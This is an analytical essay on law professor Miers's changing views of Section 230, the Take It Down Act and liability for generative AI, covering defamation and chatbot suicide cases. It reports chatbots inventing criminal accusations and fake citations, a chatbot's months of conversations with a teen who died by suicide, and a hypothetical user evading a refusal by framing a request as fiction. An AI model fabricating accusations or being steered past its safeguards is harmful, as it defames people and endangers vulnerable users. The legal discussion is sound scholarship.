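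Meta relied on a sentence in the statute that begins "No cause of action may be brought". The judges took this to mean that Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws. They pointed out that Congress explicitly refers to immunity from suit when it wants to create it, as it has in other statutes. They admitted that their court had used "immunity" loosely in the past, but said it had never decided whether Section 230 provides immunity from suit. The Tenth Circuit, the only appeals court that had decided the question, reached the same answer in 2016.

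Critics of the ruling were scathing. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms…*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) quoted the Ninth Circuit's own 2008 Roommates.com decision, which said that Section 230 must protect websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". The 2026 judges cited that decision several times but never addressed this passage. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Mike Masnick added that the judges had got the drafting history wrong. He cited Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a book on Section 230 and says Congress added the disputed sentence to the law precisely to prevent litigation.

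The privacy group EPIC, which had joined a brief in the case, explained that without the general rule, companies could appeal every ruling as it came, dragging lawsuits out indefinitely and making them more expensive for everyone.

Masnick's headline overstates the damage. If the restaurant sues the review site in California, the judge can still dismiss the case at the start, and with facts that simple probably will. The ruling matters when the judge wrongly refuses to dismiss. The site then has to pay for the exchange of evidence, and perhaps a trial, before an appeals court will normally review the mistake. It can ask for permission to appeal sooner, but the trial judge refused Meta's request to do so in an earlier round of the same litigation. Meta can afford to wait, but a small site would probably settle or delete the review, and Miers's argument about affordable defences was meant to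 help small sites.

### The Take It Down Act

Less than two months after Miers's March essay, Congress found another way around Section 230 by passing the Take It Down Act. President Trump signed it in May 2025, and in June Miers published a long analysis of it, with additional comments by Goldman.

The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison where the victim is an adult and three where the victim is a child. The law also requires websites to take an image down within 48 hours of a valid removal request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC can penalise websites that don't comply.

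Miers called such images a serious and gendered harm, and most of her criticism is about how little a removal request has to contain. The sender must sign it, describe the image, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that the image appeared without consent. American copyright law has a similar removal system, but it requires the sender to declare, under penalty of perjury, that they have the authority to complain. The Take It Down Act requires no such declaration, sets no penalty for lying and gives the person who posted the image no chance to object. A service risks an investigation if it keeps an unlawful image up, but is protected if it removes a lawful one in good faith.

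Goldman listed what a careful service would have to establish within the 48 hours, including whether the person complaining is the person in the image, whether that person consented, and whether the First Amendment protects the image anyway. He suggested that services would simply delete the image instead, writing that the choice is "not a hard question."

Speed also matters to the person in the picture. The law grew out of an incident in October 2023, when classmates ran photos from two high school students' social media accounts through "nudify" tools. The students' families asked Congress to act. Other remedies work badly for victims. Section 230 generally protects the website from lawsuits, the person who posted the image may be anonymous, and a copyright claim is little use against a fake that somebody else made. Giving the poster a hearing first would leave the image up while it spread.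 That is a good reason to reject some of what Miers wanted, but it does not explain why Congress left out a penalty for false requests, which would not have delayed removal.

Miers thought the law might also fail some victims. It excludes adults who voluntarily exposed "what is depicted" in public or commercially. If that phrase refers to a body rather than a particular image, sex workers could lose protection for pictures they never agreed to publish. She also noted that the law does not exempt private messaging. A service with end-to-end encryption cannot see what its users send, so the law may push it to weaken the encryption.

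She worried most about who would enforce the law. Trump had told Congress that he planned to use it for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. Miers expected the FTC to go easy on X, then under Elon Musk, and to pursue small sites for LGBTQ users. Goldman doubted that the large services would challenge the law in court, since they were trying not to provoke the president. Miers had made a similar point a year earlier, when she wrote about companies leaving lawsuits to others.

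She ended by asking whether the Take It Down Act was needed at all. Mr. Deepfakes, a notorious site for fake sexual images, had closed before the law took effect, and lawsuits by San Francisco's city attorney had shut down at least ten similar sites. The lawsuits support her point, but the closure of Mr. Deepfakes may not. She compared it to what happened after FOSTA-SESTA, when sites shut down to avoid a new law. If that comparison is right, the Take It Down Act was already working when Mr. Deepfakes closed.

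Services had until May 2026 to set up their removal systems, so no one could test her forecasts or Goldman's before then. The relevant evidence is how many requests turn out to be false and which companies the FTC pursues.

### Satire made with AI

In July 2025, an episode of the cartoon *South Park* ended with a realistic AI-made video of a naked Donald Trump walking through a desert. The show's creators also put the video online. Miers and Kerry Smith, a student about to start her second year at Akron, asked whether this was now a crime.

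Miers and Smith thought the video might violate the Take It Down Act. It showed Trump's genitals, he had presumably not consented, and the Act has no exemption for parody. The answer would depend largely on whether a reasonable person could tell the video from a real one, and screenshots were already circulating without the surrounding jokes. Miers and Smith expected Paramount's lawyers to keep the programme's creators out of trouble. They worried more about an anonymous Reddit user who made something similar and could not afford a legal fight over it.

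Their warning that mocking the president with AI could land someone in prison goes further than their analysis supports. The law does not apply to images of adults that are a matter of public concern, and they argue convincingly and at length that this one was. It is still fair to worry about the Reddit user, because a threat of prosecution can silence people even when the prosecution would fail.

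The more ambitious part of the article is about AI and the First Amendment more broadly. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had suggested in the NetChoice case that some uses of AI in publishing might fall outside the amendment, and a federal judge had since declined to treat the outputs of Character.AI, a chatbot service, as protected speech. Miers and Smith feared that a government unable to ban a message would ban the use of AI to make it, and they called the line between human and machine expression "imaginary". Their example, *South Park*, supports only part of this argument. The show's creators decided what to say about the president and used AI to say it, much as they might have used a camera, so the result is clearly human expression. A chatbot's reply to a lonely teenager is different, because nobody at the company chose the words.

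The free speech argument also weakens AI companies' Section 230 defense, because the more a chatbot's output counts as the company's own speech, the harder it is to claim that the words came from somebody else, as the law requires. By January 2026 Miers was describing AI providers as partial creators of what their systems produce.

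## What has Miers argued about Section 230 and generative AI, and how has the view changed?

In February 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for less than three months, the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. During the argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI writes poetry and polemics, which goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that Section 230 does not protect that. He then added "Let's assume that's right" and returned to recommendations. The Washington Examiner's headline, *AI chatbots aren't protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says*, left out that he was making an assumption to set up a question. The court decided the case that May without interpreting Section 230.

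Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, argued the next day in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (2023) that Gorsuch's assumption was correct. He relied on the words "in part" in the statute's definition of an information content provider. ChatGPT writes the text itself, whereas Twitter does not draft its users' tweets and a search engine mostly points to existing pages. Perault allowed that a company using the same technology only to rank search results might still be protected.

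He did not welcome his own conclusion, because he expected companies to hold products back for fear of lawsuits and small companies to suffer most. He suggested that Congress give AI companies a narrow immunity for about two years while researchers studied what the systems produced.

Miers, then at Chamber of Progress, replied in March with a Techdirt article, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*, and debated Perault on a Lawfare podcast. She agreed with him about the cost of lawsuits and quoted him at length on it, but they disagreed about whether AI companies already had the protection they needed.

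### The March 2023 argument

Miers started from *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, the source of the three-part test that many courts use. Like the review site that the restaurant sued, a defendant must show that it provides an online service, that the claim treats it as a publisher, and that the content came from somebody else. The third part is the difficult one for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Courts decide whether a service helped to create content by asking whether it made a "material contribution" to what makes the content unlawful. The judges held that Roommates.com had done so with its compulsory questions, but that Section 230 covered whatever users typed in its blank box for additional comments. Similarly, the review site can put the diner's review at the top of the page without becoming responsible for the claim about rotten fish.

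Miers compared ChatGPT to the blank box because it produces nothing until a user types a prompt. She also argued that OpenAI did not encourage unlawful requests and had trained ChatGPT to refuse many of them. She described ChatGPT as continuing a text plausibly, based on patterns in public writing, and concluded that its output was "entirely composed of third-party information scraped from the web".

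She also relied on precedents. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a federal appeals court applied Section 230 to snippets, the short extracts that Google automatically displays with its search results. In *Obado v. Magedson*, another court applied it to autocomplete, even though the plaintiff complained that the suggestions linked his name with the word "criminal". Miers reasoned that if Section 230 protected Google when it cut up and rearranged other people's words, it should protect OpenAI for doing the same.

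Her policy argument was about independent developers, who were already building their own versions of ChatGPT and could not afford a stream of lawsuits. Because users can type anything, a malicious user could bait a model into defaming him and then sue. She also feared that companies without Section 230 would stop building safeguards. Websites faced this "moderator's dilemma" before 1996, but the worry makes less sense for generative AI. If the law treats an AI company as an author of its model's output, the company gains nothing by leaving that output unfiltered and has every reason to add filters.

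Miers admitted that AI companies would face an "uphill battle" in court. Section 230 would probably not protect OpenAI if it hard-coded unlawful answers into ChatGPT. Plaintiffs were also avoiding Section 230 by suing over dangerous product design instead of content, and some judges had started to limit its protection to a publisher's traditional editorial functions.

### A sentence nobody else wrote

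The comparison with snippets fails when the model makes something up. A reader commenting under Miers's article described an example from the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. ChatGPT's answer to a question about the accusations against a man included a guilty plea he never made, supported by invented quotations from Reuters and *The Guardian*.

A snippet repeats words that somebody put on a website, and the injured person can sue the author. But nobody had written that this man pleaded guilty. The individual words were already on the web, as they are for almost any sentence. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, cites law professor Eugene Volokh's observation that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has come across. Another reader of Miers's article noted that a brewer can get water, yeast and malt from three different people and still be responsible for the beer.

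Miers partly conceded this in the comments, writing that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest IMO", especially as courts were becoming reluctant to apply Section 230 to similar cases. She preferred to argue that the user creates the content by typing the prompt. That works if the prompt contains the accusation, but not in the case of the man with the invented guilty plea, because the person asking had never mentioned a plea.

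Cox and Wyden, who wrote Section 230, were also sceptical that it covers AI output when Jurecic, Perault and colleagues (2023) interviewed them for *Cox and Wyden on Section 230 and Generative AI*. In Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn't protect AI chatbots* (2023), Cox discussed a case in which ChatGPT falsely described a law professor as a sexual harasser and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. He said there was "no question that the computer is creating some original content". Courts go by a statute's text rather than what its authors say 27 years later, but here the text supports the same conclusion.

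*Sorry Sydney*, a response to Perault from the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that an AI company would lose Section 230 protection even if it shared the creation of an answer with the user and the people who wrote the training data, because being responsible "in part" is enough. Public Knowledge also rejects the argument that small developers need protection. A small restaurant finds it harder than a national chain to defend a food poisoning case, it says, but that does not justify "making it easier for small businesses to poison people".

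### From "perhaps" to "partial creators"

By December 2023, Miers had become much less confident. *Provider Liability for Generative AI Companies* (Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak, 2023) examines *Walters v. OpenAI*, an early defamation case about a chatbot. Fred Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It produced a story in which Mark Walters, a radio host with no connection to the lawsuit, had embezzled money from a gun rights group. Riehl got repeated warnings that ChatGPT could not open the document, and he checked the story and never published it. Neither he nor Walters could reproduce it in new chats.

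Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak rejected OpenAI's argument that it had not published anything. They still thought Walters should lose because of the warnings, because OpenAI did not know the story was false, and because it had done him no obvious harm. On Section 230, they wrote only that AI companies could "perhaps" rely on it, to the extent that outputs come entirely from what third parties supply. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on grounds much like theirs. OpenAI won without Section 230, but the case took almost two years, the kind of delay Miers had warned about.

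The same article contains the beginnings of her later view. It argues that the First Amendment protects AI companies because their choices in fine-tuning a model "mirror editorial decisions", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the words came from somebody else.

Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak also objected to the general direction of new legislation, including a 2023 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to deny generative AI any protection under Section 230. Mike Masnick argued against the bill in Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*. It applied to any AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from a person's prompts or data. Masnick thought this would include Google's search summaries and, before long, any social network that helped users polish their posts, which is a good objection to the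 drafting. He also suggested that the senators would need a bill only if Section 230 already covered AI. That argument is weaker, because legislatures often pass laws to resolve uncertainty.

*Generative AI Is Doomed* (Goldman, 2024) lists four possible answers to the question of who is responsible for an output: the company, the user, both or nobody. Miers did most of the work on the 35 pictures for this lecture, using the image generator DALL-E. They illustrate the problem because she contributed a great deal to them, but the system also added things that nobody asked for. Her prompt for a medieval crowd celebrating robots specified the clock tower, the musicians and the slogans on the signs, but some of the details never appeared. DALL-E also tended to draw people as white and male, and Miers sometimes had to override it.

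By January 2026 she had changed her position on whether Section 230 protects generative AI. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, she said that chatbots "don't merely 'remix' third-party content" but generate speech that expresses their developers' "own editorial framing". In her view, this makes AI companies "at least partial 'creators'" of the output, so Section 230 doesn't protect them. She made an exception, for fairness, when a user deliberately gets around a company's reasonable safeguards. She also said that the law would eventually need a new immunity designed for generative AI and its mixed authorship, though Goldman had called the idea of regulators shielding generative AI an "ivory-tower fantasy".

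Her conclusion is sound, but her reason for it is doubtful. She told Reason that chatbots are "tightly controlled" systems that reflect their developers' intentions, but in 2023 she and Philadelphia-Kossak had called the models a "black box" that even their builders do not fully understand. Nobody at OpenAI intended to call Mark Walters an embezzler, and the story reflected no editorial view of him. A simpler reason Section 230 does not apply is that OpenAI built and ran the system that composed the sentence, and the statute does not require a creator to have meant what it created.

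Miers does not seem to have explained publicly why she changed her mind, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely is that her free speech argument replaced her Section 230 argument, since what she told Reason about editorial framing closely follows what she had written about the First Amendment. The courts' growing reluctance, which she had noticed in 2023, and her move from Chamber of Progress to a university may also have contributed. Her policy aim changed much less than her reading of the statute. In both 2023 and 2026, she wanted AI companies to have some protection from lawsuits over what users do with their products.

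### One false accusation under both views

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot whether a local restaurant owner has ever been in trouble with the law. The chatbot falsely answers that she went to prison for insurance fraud, which no website has ever suggested.

On Miers's 2023 view, the AI company could ask the judge to dismiss the owner's lawsuit at once, because the prompt came from the customer and the material came from the web. The owner would then have nobody to sue, since the customer only asked a question. Volokh warned that immunity in such cases would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". On the 2026 view, Section 230 does not protect the company, because it partly created the accusation. The owner would still have to prove defamation, including that the company was at fault.

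Now suppose a rival restaurateur asks the chatbot to write the accusation. It refuses, so he spends an evening disguising the request as a scene from a novel until he gets a convincing news report accusing the owner of fraud, which he posts on the review site. Miers's 2023 argument is much stronger here, because the accusation came from the rival. In 2026 she would still want to shield the company from liability, but it is less clear how. If the company partly created the report, Section 230 as now written does not protect it, however hard the rival worked to get the report. A new immunity would fill this gap. The owner can sue the rival in any case, and the review site keeps its ordinary protection because the rival provided the post.

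Like any test of reasonable care, the new immunity would be hard for a judge to apply at the start of a case, so a small developer might go broke even if it won. Congress could avoid some of this by listing the safeguards that qualify, but the list would soon be out of date.

### The lawsuits over suicides

Some of the most serious claims against chatbot companies involve deaths rather than damage to reputation. In March 2026, Miers and three other law professors wrote about the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando who died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the chatbot's maker, Character Technologies, and other families brought similar suits against it and OpenAI.

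The professors' legal argument depends on the difference between factual and proximate cause. A chatbot is a factual cause of a death if the death would not have happened without it. Negligence law also requires proximate cause, a connection close enough for the law to hold someone responsible. The professors accepted that a chatbot might sometimes be a factual cause, but thought most claims would fail on proximate cause because suicide results from many things, such as depression, isolation and access to a gun. They wanted governments to focus on mental health care, financial security and places for teenagers to go.

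This is reasonable as social policy but weaker as a legal argument. A death can have several legal causes, and a company can be responsible for one of them, particularly if it could foresee the danger. According to the complaint, Character.AI's system had cut off earlier conversations when Setzer raised suicide. That is evidence of a safeguard, but also that the company knew about the risk. The essay is also in some tension with what Miers had told Reason two months earlier, that chatbots reflect their developers' intentions. The essay describes them as general-purpose tools and attributes the troubling content to users and "personalized interactions".

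The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains that the families' lawyers treat the chatbot as a defectively designed product, like a car with bad brakes, and mostly avoid arguing about content. If a court accepts this, neither the First Amendment nor Section 230 blocks the claim, and the company has to meet the safety standards that apply to manufacturers. Miers identified the same way around Section 230 in March 2023.

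In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims by Setzer's mother go ahead. Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character Technologies and Google, which she had also sued, had agreed to settle with her and several other families. Her case is therefore unlikely to resolve the argument about causation, but other cases might. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

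### What courts have decided

AI companies have been slow to test Section 230. An interviewee told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not used it as a defence, and took this as a sign that companies doubted it would work. Companies may also not want to risk a ruling that would hurt them in later cases when they can win on other grounds, as OpenAI did against Walters.

Even so, one American judge has ruled on the question. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes *Bouck v. Meta*, brought by people who lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's AI tool, which generates new text and images from an advertiser's message. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would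 not have produced the wording without the scammers' prompts, but wrote that the "language is still the creation of Meta".

This rejects the argument Miers considered her strongest in 2023. On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about similar scams, because Section 230 still covered the plaintiffs' complaint that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. He thus distinguished between distributing a scammer's words and writing new ones.

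*Bouck* is a limited precedent because it is a trial court's decision, and at that stage Seeborg had to assume that the allegations were true. In June he dismissed the case because of the same argument that had got the plaintiffs past Section 230. He reasoned that if Meta had helped to write false statements that persuaded people to buy shares, the claim was really about securities fraud, and federal law barred the plaintiffs from bringing it under state law.

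No court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI output when the Daily Journal reviewed the question. It gave *Wolf River v. Google* as an example of a pending claim. In that case, a company says Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above search results, made accusations that appeared nowhere online and cited sources that did not contain them. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over an earlier chatbot, Bard, which had allegedly linked him to sexual assaults. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents at this stage and left the new questions about AI for later.

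In 2026 a German court went further. The Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims in its AI Overviews that connected two publishers with scams and subscription traps. According to Techdirt, the judges found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies and that none of the linked pages supported the accusations. They called the accusations Google's own statements and rejected its argument that users could check the links.

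Section 230 does not apply in Germany, and the ruling does not bind American judges, but its facts directly test Miers's comparison with snippets, and the comparison fails. The Munich judges also disagreed in part with her later view that AI companies are responsible for output because it expresses their editorial choices. They held Google responsible for the words, but they called an AI's opinion the result of an algorithm and saw the service mainly as a business activity, so they gave little weight to Google's free speech interests. Google has said it will appeal.
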